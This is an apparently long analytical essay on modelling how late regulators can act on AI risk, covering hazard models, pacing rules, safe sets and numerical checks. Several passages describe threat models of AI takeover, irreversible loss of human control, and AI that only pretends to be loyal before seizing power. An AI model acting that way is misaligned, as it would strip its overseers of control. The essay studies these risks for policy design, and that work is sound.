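dS/dt = aσ × y(s), with y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5√(s/0.05)

The constant θ sets the overall speed. The factor 10^F accounts for AI's help with the research, which runs ten times as fast at F = 1 as at F = 0 on the same computing power. Because of the square root, quadrupling the computing power only doubles the speed.

In the second equation, σ is 0.0861, the knowledge gained per month when safety research gets 5 per cent of computing power, its usual share. Putting all computing power into safety research speeds up learning by a factor of only 2.74. The factor a, whose true value is unknown, is the productivity of safety research relative to Gan's fitted value, so a = 0.5 means the same research yields half as much knowledge.

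The hazard of catastrophe, here an irreversible loss of human control over AI, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard per month at capability F, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion, and the company keeps that knowledge as its models improve.

A slower company spends longer at each level, which adds state hazard, so slowing down helps only if the company learns enough in the extra time.

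### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by a group that forecasts AI progress. It describes four ways in which the US government could slow frontier development:

- a temporary pause, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research that companies have to publish;
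- a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier;
- a cap on risk, such as a 1 per cent existential risk per company per month, as judged by independent assessors.

The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best of these if assessors do it well, but also the hardest to set up and the easiest for a malicious government to abuse.

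A worked example from the AI Futures Project supplies five of Gan's inputs. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A risk cap reduces that chance to about 40 per cent. There are three frontier companies, and a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The AI Futures Project offers these figures as illustrations and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan fits θ, σ and the level of the hazard to these figures and adds further assumptions, such as an equal split between state and step hazard at full speed. The dates below therefore follow from these figures and assumptions, and are not forecasts.

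### A safe set that moves

The state consists of F, S and the date, and the date determines K. The controls are the shares x and s. The default path is full speed, with half of computing power going to capability research.

The first of the safe set's two conditions caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 per cent for each of the three companies. Since the hazard depends on the pace of development, the same state can be acceptable at a slow pace and unacceptable at a fast one. If the state hazard alone exceeds the cap, the state is unacceptable at any pace.

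The second condition is that the company must reach every level of capability no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because the rival could overtake it at any level. The minimum allowed capability therefore rises over time. The company can stay at F = 0 until month 12, but it must reach 0.10 by month 18, 0.29 by month 24, 0.49 by month 27 and the target by month 30. A company that waited until month 27 and then caught up would meet the final deadline but would already have left the safe set.

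### How productive safety research has to be

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge divides the hazard by e^S, so the company needs

S ≥ ln 57 ≈ 4.05

The fastest it can learn is 0.0861 × 2.74 ≈ 0.236 a month at the fitted productivity, with all computing power in safety research. It therefore needs at least 4.05/0.236 ≈ 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30, so the company has time to spare if a = 1. Lower productivity lengthens the learning time in proportion, and below

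a = 17.2/30 ≈ 0.57

no policy can satisfy both the ceiling and the deadline. A regulator who can't rule out a productivity of 0.5 can't promise both.

The bound depends on the deadline. It rises to 0.72 if the lead is six months instead of 12, which gives the company 24 months, and falls to 0.41 if the lead is two years. The AI Futures Project expects that an international agreement could provide years, and potentially decades, of extra time, which would make the ceiling much easier to keep.

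Passing this test doesn't prove that a policy exists, because under the test the company can devote everything to safety research for 30 months, but in reality it also has to get from F = 0 to F = 1 in that time.

### Learning first and developing later

Gan's learn-then-replay policy does both. For the first 12 months the company puts all its computing power into safety research and stays at F = 0. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so an eighth of it does as much capability research as half would have done at the start. The company can then follow the full-speed path exactly 12 months late and put the other seven-eighths into safety research.

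This policy works if a is at least 0.69. At that productivity, the company gains 1.96 units of safety knowledge in the first year and 2.78 in the next 18 months, or 4.74 in total. It needs more than 4.05 because it is still advancing at full pace when it reaches the target. Step hazard then equals state hazard, so the company has to halve the total hazard once more.

The chance of catastrophe during the takeoff period falls to 8 per cent, but customers get nothing for 30 months. Gan estimates this loss at 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. If customers get most of the spare computing power after the first year, the policy needs a productivity of 1.08, above the fitted value.

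For productivities between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody has shown whether any policy reaches the target before the deadline. The size of this range depends on what happens to safety knowledge as AI advances.

| Assumption | No policy works below | Learning first works from |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Safety research is three times as productive by F = 1 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
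| Half of early safety knowledge is lost by F = 1 | 0.49 | 1.07 |

The last row is the most worrying. If methods that work on today's models partly fail on later ones, learning first doesn't work even at the fitted productivity.

### The latest start

The same numbers give a limit on how long the company can stay on the default path, which Gan doesn't calculate. Suppose productivity is 0.69. At full speed, safety knowledge grows by 0.0861 × 0.69 ≈ 0.0594 a month. With everything in safety research it grows by at most 0.1626 a month. If the company switches at month z, it can reach 4.05 by month 30 only if

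0.0594z + 0.1626(30 − z) ≥ 4.05

which gives z ≤ 8.0. The point of no return therefore comes by about month 8. The hazard at that date is only about 0.018 a month, little more than a third of the ceiling, and on the default path it doesn't reach the ceiling until month 12. A regulator who waited for the hazard to approach the ceiling would act about four months too late.

Month 8 is an upper limit on the date. The calculation leaves no computing power for development after the switch, although capability still has to rise from about 0.15 to 1. It also ignores step hazard. The true date is earlier, but the formula doesn't show how much earlier.

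A policy that does work gives a limit from the other side. Let the company pause at month z, spend 12 months on safety research alone, and then resume the full-speed path a year late with all spare computing power in safety research. It meets both conditions if it pauses before the hazard reaches the ceiling and

0.0861a × [z + 2.74 × 12 + 2.59(18 − z)] ≥ 4.74

The three terms in the bracket are learning before, during and after the pause. The next table gives both limits in months.

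| Productivity a | Full speed breaks the ceiling | Any later switch fails | A 12-month pause works if it starts by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11.7 | 2.1 | No start works |
| 0.69 | 12.0 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 13.1 |

At a productivity of 0.69, the last date for action is between month 0 and month 8. At the fitted productivity, the two limits meet, and the company can wait until the hazard is about to reach the ceiling. A regulator has to plan for the lowest productivity that the evidence can't rule out, so the last date depends heavily on how much people know about safety research. Evidence that ruled out productivities below 0.8 would make it safe to wait until month 6.7.

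The deadline matters even more. At a productivity of 0.69, each extra month before the deadline moves the upper limit about 1.6 months later, until the hazard ceiling becomes the tighter constraint.

### Under the ceiling but still in danger

A company can stay in this safe set and still run a high risk of catastrophe. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77 per cent chance, slightly more than at full speed. Gan simulates a company that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling, and then only as much as necessary. At the fitted productivity, it arrives exactly 12 months late, with a 64.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay satisfies the same ceiling and deadline with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. A limit on cumulative hazard would distinguish between the two policies.

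Gan also compares the ceiling with the other pacing rules, setting each to cause a 12-month delay. The table shows how far each rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent, in percentage points.

| Rule | Baseline | Safety research three times as productive by F = 1 | State hazard continues after F = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 58.6 | 63.2 | 64.3 |
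| Pause, with research computing power moved to safety | 54.8 | 55.3 | 55.5 |
| Pause, with all computing power for customers | 12.3 | 13.4 | 11.8 |
| Risk ceiling | 10.5 | 65.0 | 52.3 |
| Older models only for AI research | 6.8 | 18.9 | 29.8 |

Gan's baseline seems to contradict the AI Futures Project, which prefers a risk cap because it slows development late. Minimum shares slow it mainly at low capability, when the Project thinks time is worth less. They disagree because the Project expects smarter AI systems to help with alignment, whereas the baseline treats a month of safety research as equally productive at every level of capability. If its productivity instead triples as capability rises, the risk cap does best.

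Disappointing safety research also affects the rules differently. Under minimum shares and pauses, the dates stay the same and the risk changes. Under the ceiling, the hazard stays the same and the delay grows. At half the fitted productivity, the delay is at least 25 months, which misses the deadline.

If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points, because the company would spend longer at every level. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, because the company would come out with more computing power and pass through the dangerous levels faster.

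### If the danger continues after F = 1

Most of these results assume that the danger ends when the company reaches the target. Gan justifies this by arguing that an AI system that capable, if people still control it, could help align its successors. The last column of the table drops this assumption, so state hazard continues at F = 1 and falls as safety knowledge grows. Gan rescales the hazard so that full speed still carries a 75 per cent total chance of catastrophe. The risk ceiling and the rule on older models benefit the most from this change, because they delay the company late, and the safety knowledge it gains during the delay lowers the hazard for the whole period afterwards.

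Learn-then-replay looks worse if the hazard functions still apply after arrival. At a productivity of 0.69, the final model has a state hazard of about 0.025 a month on arrival. If safety research then returns to its usual 5 per cent share, the hazard falls by about 6 per cent a month, and the cumulative hazard from then on is 0.025/0.0594, or about 0.41. This gives a 34 per cent chance of catastrophe after a successful arrival and raises the total risk from 8 to 39 per cent. The latest start doesn't change, because the ceiling and the deadline apply only up to month 30.

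A stricter target does change it. Suppose the company must arrive with at least a 90 per cent chance that no catastrophe ever follows. Even if it puts all its computing power into safety research from then on, it needs

2.82 × e^(−S)/0.1626 ≤ 0.105

or S of at least 5.10 on arrival. At a productivity of 0.69, the most it can have by month 30 is 4.88, so the point of no return has passed before month 0. All of this still assumes that capability stays at 1. A company that went on to build stronger models would face more step hazard and probably more state hazard.

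The loss from delay also depends on what happens after the target is reached. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion paper, points out that slower development postpones everything a finished frontier provides. If customers then receive all the computing power that capability research no longer needs, they lose more from a delay.

### If the starting risk is lower

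Many people would put the risk at full speed well below 75 per cent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent, and reruns the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 per cent. The bounds of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same.

Gan sets the ceiling at the level where a company that slows down only as much as it must arrives exactly 12 months late. So when the hazard falls, the ceiling falls with it, to 0.0102 a month for a full-speed risk of 25 per cent and 0.0018 for 5 per cent. The final model therefore stays 57 times over the limit, and the company needs just as much safety knowledge.

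A regulator might instead keep the ceiling at 0.0492 because that is how much danger people will accept. With a full-speed risk of 25 per cent, the final model's hazard would then be only about 12 times the ceiling. The company would need S of 2.48, and the bounds would fall to 0.35 and 0.46. At a productivity of 0.69, the last date for action would move from month 8 at the latest to about month 16, when the hazard on the default path reaches the ceiling. Two modellers who agree that AI is less dangerous than the AI Futures Project supposes can therefore disagree about the date by eight months or more if one defines the safe set by a fixed level of danger and the other by a level that shrinks with the risk estimate.

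### Rivals at home and abroad

The model has one regulator whose rule the company obeys. The companion papers on rivalry and verification show what changes when companies or countries compete.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three companies compete for a commercial prize. They pass through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 per cent. If that rule could delay them by at most 12 months, the risk would be 47 per cent. If only one company slowed to the pace of the 69-month rule, the others would slow down only partly and the risk would still be 57 per cent. A single company can therefore reduce the risk much less than a regulator can.

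A policy that succeeds domestically can fail globally when there is a foreign rival. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a leader that obeys a monthly risk ceiling and a rival that keeps racing. The leader's own risk falls, but the global chance of catastrophe rises from 80 to 97 per cent. The ceiling slows the leader late, when capability is high, so the rival, whose programme is less safe, nearly catches up.

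If both countries pause, growing computing power steadily shortens the time to respond to a secret violation, so detecting one in time takes more and more monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring is worth its cost to both countries until month 18.9. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement could last until at least month 31.8.

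## One model, several safe sets: a worked comparison

Gan's model varies the danger and the deadline but keeps one safe set almost throughout. The model in this section holds the AI fixed and varies the definition of an acceptable state, to show how much the choice of safe set matters. It is an illustration. All its numbers are invented, and its dates are not predictions.

### The model

The state has three variables. A is the capability of the AI systems in use, v is the pace at which it grows, in points a year, and I is the capacity of human institutions, where 100 is the most they can have. With time in years,

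dA/dt = v

dv/dt = −b, where people choose b between 0 and 5

dI/dt = 2 − 0.1A, except that I cannot rise above 100

The model starts with A = 0, v = 10 and I = 100. On the default path b is zero, so capability rises by 10 points a year. People can brake, but this lowers the pace, v, by at most 5 each year, and in the basic version v cannot go below zero. The 2 in the last equation represents rebuilding, such as hiring and training, which always runs at its maximum. The 0.1A represents erosion, which grows as more capable systems take over more of the work.

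Full braking from a pace of v takes v/5 years. The average pace over that time is v/2, so capability rises by another v²/10. At the starting pace, braking takes two years and capability rises by 10 more points.

### Three latest dates to act

Suppose people can correct AI systems as long as A is at most 30. On the default path, A passes 30 in year 3. But people have to start braking while there is still room to stop, so the kernel contains only the states where

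A + v²/10 ≤ 30

On the default path, A is 10t and v is 10. The condition becomes 10t + 10 ≤ 30, so the latest date to act is year 2.0.

Suppose also that AI systems cannot take over while A is at most 60, and that the modeller, to be cautious, treats any higher value as a takeover. The same algebra gives 10t + 10 ≤ 60, so the latest date is 5.0. The visible failure comes at 6.0.

Aubin (2008), in *Ockham's razor*, derives a general formula for this kind of deadline. If x is the present position, u the speed, c the largest possible change in speed per unit of time and L the limit, the last moment to act is

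(L − x)/u − u/(2c)

The first term is the time until the limit is reached, and the second is the allowance for stopping. Aubin calls the result the warning time, or *kairos*, a Greek word for the opportune moment. With x = 0, u = 10 and c = 5, the warning time is L/10 − 1, which is 2.0 for a limit of 30 and 5.0 for a limit of 60.

The third safe set requires I to stay at 50 or above forever, which amounts to another limit on capability. Rebuilding and erosion balance when 0.1A = 2, or A = 20. If capability stops above 20, institutions lose the same amount every year and eventually fall below any floor, whereas they lose nothing if it stops at 20 or lower. The effective limit is therefore 20, and people have to act by year 1.0.

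On the default path, capacity stays at 100 until year 2 and then follows

I = 100 − (t − 2)²/2

Institutional capacity falls to 50 in year 12, so people have to act 11 years before the failure becomes visible. At that point, capacity hasn't begun to fall. Of the three safe sets, the institutional one has the earliest deadline and the latest visible failure. In year 6, when AI systems become able to take over, capacity is still at 92, and anyone judging the danger by the condition of the institutions would think they were holding up well.

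Changing the floor from 50 to 20 or 90 would leave the latest date at 1.0, because over an infinite horizon it only matters whether capacity keeps falling. The date depends heavily on the balance between rebuilding and erosion. If institutions could rebuild by 3 points a year instead of 2, the effective limit would be 30 and the latest date 2.0.

Since capacity gives no warning, a regulator needs something else to watch. Aubin's paper supplies a candidate, which is how hard people would have to brake to stay within the limit:

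v²/(2(L − A))

For the institutional limit of 20, this doubles from 2.5 in year 0 to 5 in year 1, even though capacity doesn't change. At 5, it reaches the most that people can do.

### Leaving out pace

A modeller might drop v from the state and assume that people can stop growth whenever they like. The latest dates then become 3.0 for correction, 6.0 for takeover and 2.0 for institutions, each a year later than before.

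The shorter list of variables, which omits pace, fails the test for a good state. Two worlds can both be at A = 25 while A grows by 10 points a year in one and stays constant in the other. The first will reach 35 whatever people do, and the second can stay at 25, but the model treats them as the same. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) makes this point about an object with limited acceleration. A safe set that limits only the object's position includes states from which the object is bound to cross the limit, and the remedy is to add the minimum stopping distance.

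People who trusted the simpler model would soon discover their mistake for correction and takeover, since capability would pass the limit as soon as they began to brake, but for institutions they might not discover it in their lifetimes. If they start braking in year 2, capability stops at 30 in year 4, and capacity then falls by 1 point a year, dropping below 50 in about year 53. Until then, the policy would look like a success, or at worst like a slow problem that somebody could deal with later.

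### A shorter horizon

If institutions have to stay at 50 or above only until year 30, people can let capability go past 20, because the decline has limited time to do damage.

Let z be the year in which they start to brake, and suppose it is at least 2. Capacity falls by (z − 2)²/2 before they act. During the two years of braking it falls by another 2(z − 2) + 4/3. Capability then stands at 10z + 10, so capacity loses z − 1 points a year for the remaining 28 − z years. The total may be at most 50:

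(z − 2)²/2 + 2(z − 2) + 4/3 + (z − 1)(28 − z) = 50

This simplifies to

z²/2 − 29z + 78.67 = 0

and the relevant solution is z ≈ 2.85. The next table gives the result for other horizons.

| Institutions must stay at 50 or above until | Latest date to act |
|---|---|
| Year 12 | No deadline |
| Year 15 | 5.7 |
| Year 30 | 2.85 |
| Year 100 | 1.5 |
| Forever | 1.0 |

A 30-year horizon lets people wait an extra 1.85 years, but the model leaves out the losses after year 30. If people wait until year 2.85, capacity is at the floor in year 30 and still falling by 1.85 points a year, and it reaches zero in about year 57. It is reasonable to choose 30 years because forecasts beyond that are worthless, but the modeller should at least report whether capacity is rising or falling at the end.

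The floor matters once the horizon is finite. Raising the floor from 50 to 75 brings the 30-year date forward from 2.85 to about 1.9.

### Taking capability back

In the model so far, people could stop the growth of capability but not reverse it. Suppose they can also withdraw AI systems from use, so that the pace can go below zero. In any one year, they still can't cut the pace by more than 5 points a year.

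*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) observes that if someone has already trained dangerous systems, governance has to focus on inference (running those systems), and measures aimed at training matter less. In the model, limits on training can at best bring v to zero, and reducing A requires limits on running existing systems.

Withdrawal doesn't change the dates for correction and takeover, because capability still rises by 10 points after people start to brake, and the harm in those two safe sets comes from peak capability.

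For institutions it makes a large difference, because a temporary excess is no longer fatal. Let w be the number of years past year 2 at which people act. After s years of braking and withdrawal, capability is 10(w + 2) + 10s − 2.5s². It comes back down to 20 when

s = 2 + 2√(1 + w)

By then the institutions have lost

(w + s)²/2 − s³/12

points of capacity. This equals 50 when w is about 5.5, so the latest date is about 7.5. The last stage of the withdrawal hardly affects it. The date is still about 7.5 if people also have to slow the withdrawal gradually, by no more than 5 points a year each year, so that capability doesn't overshoot zero.

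But on the path that achieves this, capability peaks near 85 in year 9.5, far above the takeover limit of 60. It stays above 60 from year 6 to nearly year 13, and above the correction limit of 30 from year 3 to about year 14. The calculation assumes that for nearly five years after the peak, people steadily withdraw systems they can't correct, some of which could overpower them, and that the systems don't resist.

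A more careful model would make the available actions depend on the state. If people can withdraw AI systems only while they can still correct them, capability has to peak at 30 or lower, and the latest date for the institutions is 2.0. If withdrawal works until AI systems can take over, the latest date is 5.0. Most of the apparent gain from adding withdrawal came from using it in states where it probably wouldn't be available.

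### Requiring everything at once

Someone who wants to satisfy all three safe sets has to act by year 1.0 if capability can't come down and by year 2.0 if it can. In the second case, braking from year 2 brings capability to exactly 30 in year 4 and back to 20 in year 6, and the institutions lose less than 3 points.

| Version of the model | Correction (A ≤ 30) | No takeover (A ≤ 60) | Institutions (I ≥ 50) | All three |
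|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failure on the default path | 3.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Latest date to act, basic model | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Horizon of 30 years | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.85 | 2.0 |
| Pace left out of the state | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Capability can be withdrawn | 2.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |

In this model, the date for all three together always equals the earliest of the other dates in its row, because braking as hard as possible is the best response to all three problems. In general it could be earlier than all of them, as in the example of the emergency authority. If the country also had to keep capability at 25 or more from year 5 onwards, to match a rival, no course of action could meet all the requirements forever, even starting in year 0, because capability of 25 is low enough for correction but high enough to wear the institutions down.

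In the basic model, the choice of safe set makes the largest difference, with four years between institutions and takeover. Leaving out pace adds exactly one year in every column, because stopping uses up 10 points and the default path covers 10 points in a year. The horizon affects only the institutions safe set, because damage to institutions accumulates for decades, while capability peaks within two years of the decision to act. When each safe set is used alone, the new action also affects only institutions, and its effect of 6.5 years is the largest in the table.

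Which choice matters most therefore depends on the other choices. Someone who requires all three safe sets gains one year from withdrawal instead of 6.5, because the correction limit becomes binding.

Published climate models show similar shifts. Aengenheyster and colleagues compute the point of no return for two temperature limits, requiring a 67 per cent chance of staying within each limit in 2100. Their moderate policy raises the share of renewable energy by 2 percentage points a year, their fast policy raises it by 5, and their extreme policy ends emissions at once.

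| Policy | 2 degrees | 2 degrees, with carbon removal | 1.5 degrees | 1.5 degrees, with carbon removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 2051 | 2058 | 2034 | 2042 |
| Fast | 2045 | 2052 | 2027 | 2036 |
| Moderate | 2035 | 2042 | 2018 | 2026 |

Treating a gradual policy as an instant one moves the date by 16 years, about as much as changing the temperature limit does. Carbon removal adds seven to nine years in every row, but its counterpart in the AI model, withdrawing capability, adds nothing to the first two columns. The difference comes from the safe set. Aengenheyster and colleagues check the temperature only in 2100, so a path may exceed the limit before then and come back. They acknowledge that ruling out such overshoots would make their dates earlier. A temperature overshoot may be survivable, but if capability passes the point where AI can take over, there may be nobody able to bring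 it back down.

### Five situations

The model reduces each safe set to a number, and many disputes about AI concern situations that these numbers don't describe. A coup, for example, changes neither A nor v, and could leave I at 100 if capacity measures only how competent officials are. The next table goes back to the verbal definitions. Each entry shows whether the situation is in the safe set now, which is a weaker condition than being in the kernel.

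| Situation | People can correct AI | No AI takeover | Human institutions govern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctable AI used in a coup | Depends on who has to be able to correct it | Safe | Unsafe |
| Voluntary handover to well-behaved AI | Safe if people can still change the AI | Safe if people can take power back | Safe if institutions can take decisions back |
| Uncorrectable AI that has not acted | Unsafe | Safe | Safe for now |
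| Elections without real influence | Safe if the right people can correct AI | Safe if people can take power back | Unsafe |
| Enforced halt | Safe if existing AI is correctable | Safe | Depends on who enforces it and how |

In the coup, the AI works as its operators intend. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that power can still concentrate in this case, and that better alignment doesn't help if the systems are aligned to the plotters. The modeller can't fill in the first column without specifying who the correctors are. The entry in the second column may be temporary. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* says that if leaders seize power with AI that only pretends to be loyal, the coup might succeed until the systems take power for themselves. Until then, the plotters would be in a state that looks safe to them but lies outside the kernel.

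Voluntary handover is harder to classify because people may hand over trust or decisions, which Kokotajlo (2026) distinguishes in *Types of handoff to AIs*. People hand over trust when AI systems could ruin them if the systems chose to. They hand over decisions when AI systems decide by themselves, or when a human formally approves whatever the systems recommend. One of his examples is an oversight committee whose obedient superintelligent AI negotiates a treaty for it. Whenever the committee objects, the AI explains why the committee is wrong, and eventually the committee stops objecting. The situation is in all three safe sets if the committee could still dismiss the AI and govern without it. Otherwise, the handover fails the institutional test, even though everyone agreed to it and the AI never disobeyed.

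Some writers want a handover to AI systems. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats it as a main strategy for managing AI risk, arguing that human control will stop being feasible once systems are capable enough. Under its proposal, AI systems would do virtually all the work of building their successors and would also make strategic decisions. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should give most high-stakes decisions to well-tested AI systems whose values change as they reflect. For someone who accepts this argument, a permanent handover belongs in the target set. A modeller who uses the institutional safe set counts the same outcome as a failure, and improving the model's dynamics will not settle that disagreement.

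After a handover, AI systems might also hand decisions back to people. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* considers this likely enough that people shouldn't dismantle their institutions in the meantime. A reader replies that keeping the institutions isn't enough, because people who only review an AI's proposals lose the ability to produce their own, and their reviews can still sound competent long after they have lost it. The model represents this loss as the fall in I whenever A is above 20. I falls however well the AI behaves, and it falls fastest when the AI is most useful.

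The model's default path passes through the third situation between years 3 and 6, when people can no longer correct AI systems that cannot yet take over. If the systems become more capable, this situation becomes what Apollo Research calls a state of vulnerability. It argues that even solving the alignment problem wouldn't make this state secure, because an ordinary malfunction could also cause a catastrophe, and that people would have to keep preventing one indefinitely. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post doubts that such a state is so unusual, since a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and shareholders accept this because employees have strong incentives not to. The comparison suggests recording whether the AI could cause a catastrophe and also, as a hazard, how likely it is to do so. But employees would have to coordinate, while copies of a single AI system might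 share the same fault from the start.

Elections without influence are the reverse of this case. The institutions have already failed in substance, but the engineers who run the AI may still be fully able to correct it. Kulveit and colleagues describe why that might not help voters. AI-run government could become too complex for people to criticise, and reviewers of its decisions might have to rely on more AI, which would leave them with the same problem. If a few officials or companies hold the influence that voters lost, no AI has taken over. If the AI systems hold it and nobody can get it back, a takeover has happened, even though no single event marks when it happened.

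*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that would stop dangerous advances in AI but let people keep using current systems. In the model, this sets v to zero and leaves A unchanged. If A is at most 20, the halt satisfies all three safe sets, provided that the enforcers answer to the public. If A is between 20 and 30, people can still correct the AI, but the systems they keep using continue to erode their institutions, and a permanent halt guarantees that the institutions fail. To prevent that, people would have to withdraw some systems or rebuild the institutions faster.

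Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They warn that new development methods could weaken it, and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. Even a little evasion changes the classification. If capability is halted at 20 but evasion raises it by half a point a year, people lose the ability to correct AI systems after 20 years, the institutions fall below 50 after about 45, and takeover becomes possible after 80.

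## Checking a model before trusting its date

A model can give a precise date for the point of no return and still be wrong, and different errors show up in different ways. It makes sense to check the arithmetic first, since most of the later checks require rerunning the model.

### Numerical error

In an invented example used throughout, a company's AI systems have a backlog of 30 known faults. Unrepaired faults cause new ones, so the backlog grows by 10 per cent a month, and staff can repair at most 5 faults a month. The safe set is every backlog of at most 100, and the backlog must stay in that set forever. At a backlog of 50, repairing 5 faults a month cancels the growth, and above 50 the backlog grows whatever the staff do. The kernel is therefore every backlog up to 50. On the default path, with no repairs, the backlog reaches 50 after 5.1 months, which is the last date for action.

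Most models are too complicated to solve like this, so modellers use Saint-Pierre's algorithm, which Kittel and colleagues describe as follows:

1. Lay a grid of points over the safe set.
2. For each point and each action, follow the dynamics in a straight line for one time step, Δt.
3. Draw a ball around the place where the line ends, and count every grid point in it as a possible next state.
4. Run the crossing-out procedure on the grid points, using these possible next states.

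The radius of the ball is h + (Ml/2)(Δt)². Here h is the greatest distance from any safe state to the nearest grid point, M is the highest speed at which the state can move, and l limits how sharply its velocity can differ between neighbouring states. The first term allows for the gaps in the grid, and the second for the curve of the true path.

The balls make the estimated set too large. With one grid point per fault and a time step of one month, a backlog of 60 grows to 61 even under full repair. But the ball around 61 has a radius of 1, so it includes 60, and the algorithm wrongly classifies 60 as a level where the backlog can stay forever. The backlog would actually pass 100 after 16 months.

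| Grid spacing (faults) | Time step (months) | Largest backlog the algorithm keeps | Last date for action (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 80 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 53.1 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 12.0 |
| Exact solution | | 50 | 5.1 |

The error shows up as a date that keeps moving earlier as the grid gets finer. Shortening the time step without refining the grid, as in the fourth row, makes the result worse. The state then moves so little in each step that the ball always includes the state's starting point, and the algorithm never crosses anything out.

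The grid in the third row is 100 times finer than the grid in the first, and its error is about a tenth as large. With three variables, the same refinement would multiply the number of points by a million. Even a grid with 100 points per variable needs a million points for three variables and a trillion for six. At one bit per point, just recording which of the trillion points remain takes 125 gigabytes.

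A computed region can also be too small. In the climate model of Kittel and colleagues, the backwater should disappear when the restrained growth rate passes about 2.95 per cent a year, but on their grid it seems to disappear at about 2.8 per cent. A backwater is the kernel minus the states that can reach a shelter, so errors in either set affect it. Kittel and colleagues also say that their version of the capture-basin algorithm approximates the basin from the inside, which would make a date too early.

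*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) points to methods that train a neural network to approximate the boundary in models with many variables. A modeller can check such a boundary by starting simulations just inside it and running them far past the supposed deadline.

### An indicator that hides what matters

Fisheries managers have long used the kind of simple rule an AI regulator might adopt, which is to keep one indicator above a threshold. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises keeping a stock's spawning biomass (the total weight of its mature fish) above one limit and its fishing mortality below another. De Lara, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Is a management framework based on spawning-stock biomass indicators sustainable?*, tested this rule in a model that tracks the number of fish of each age.

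They call the rule sustainable if, from every stock above the biomass limit, some permitted level of fishing keeps it above the limit the next year. If older fish are heavier and more often mature, and natural mortality m is the same at every age, this holds exactly when

πe^(−m)B + γ₁w₁φ(B) ≥ B_lim for every B ≥ B_lim

B is the spawning biomass and B_lim is its limit. The left side is next year's biomass in the worst case, in which nobody fishes but all the spawners belong to the oldest age group. The first term is the weight of the survivors, where π is 1 if fish in that group can live on in the model and 0 if they can't. The second term is the weight of new spawners. In it, φ(B) is the number of young fish that join the stock, γ₁ is the share of them that are mature, and w₁ is their weight.

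For northern hake, the rule is never sustainable, however high the limit. Hake don't spawn in their first age group, so γ₁ is zero and only fish that survive from the previous year count toward the spawning stock. With the ICES limit of 100,000 tonnes and the mortality rate in the paper, a stock of old fish exactly at the limit would fall to about 82,000 tonnes in a year, even without fishing.

Bay of Biscay anchovy mature in their first age group, which makes up about 80 per cent of spawning biomass, so the answer depends on the assumption about young fish.

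| Assumption about young anchovy | Value | Value needed | Is the rule sustainable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, at the mean for 1987–2004 | 14,016 million fish | 1,312 million | Yes |
| Constant, at the geometric mean | 7,109 million fish | 1,312 million | Yes |
| Constant, at the 2002 level | 3,964 million fish | 1,312 million | Yes |
| Constant, at the 2004 level | 696 million fish | 1,312 million | No |
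| Proportional to spawning biomass | 0.84 tonnes per tonne | 1 | No |
| Ricker curve | 0 tonnes | 21,000 tonnes | No |

On the Ricker curve, very large stocks produce almost no young. De Lara and colleagues consider that failure unrealistic, because it requires an enormous stock made up entirely of old fish. They also stress that people may still be able to fish long-lived species sustainably, but not by watching spawning biomass alone.

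A modeller can also work in reverse and derive the thresholds from the age structure. *Viable harvest of monotone bioeconomic models* (2009) computes the highest thresholds that a fishery can sustain and finds that data for Chilean sea bass violate these bounds, while data for alfonsino stay within them.

A modeller can find this error in a model of the AI transition by taking all the states with the same indicator value, picking the worst, and checking which states can follow it. Suppose the indicator is the number of people who can check AI systems without help, and the minimum safe number is 80. An agency with 100 such people looks safe, but if 30 of them retire next year and training replacements takes three years, it will fall to 70 whatever it does now.

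### A slow variable left out

Lakes show what happens when a model treats something slow as constant. Phosphorus that washes in from farmland can turn a clear lake turbid, or cloudy with algae. In a minimal model, the phosphorus in the water, x, changes according to

dx/dt = a − x + r·x²/(1 + x²)

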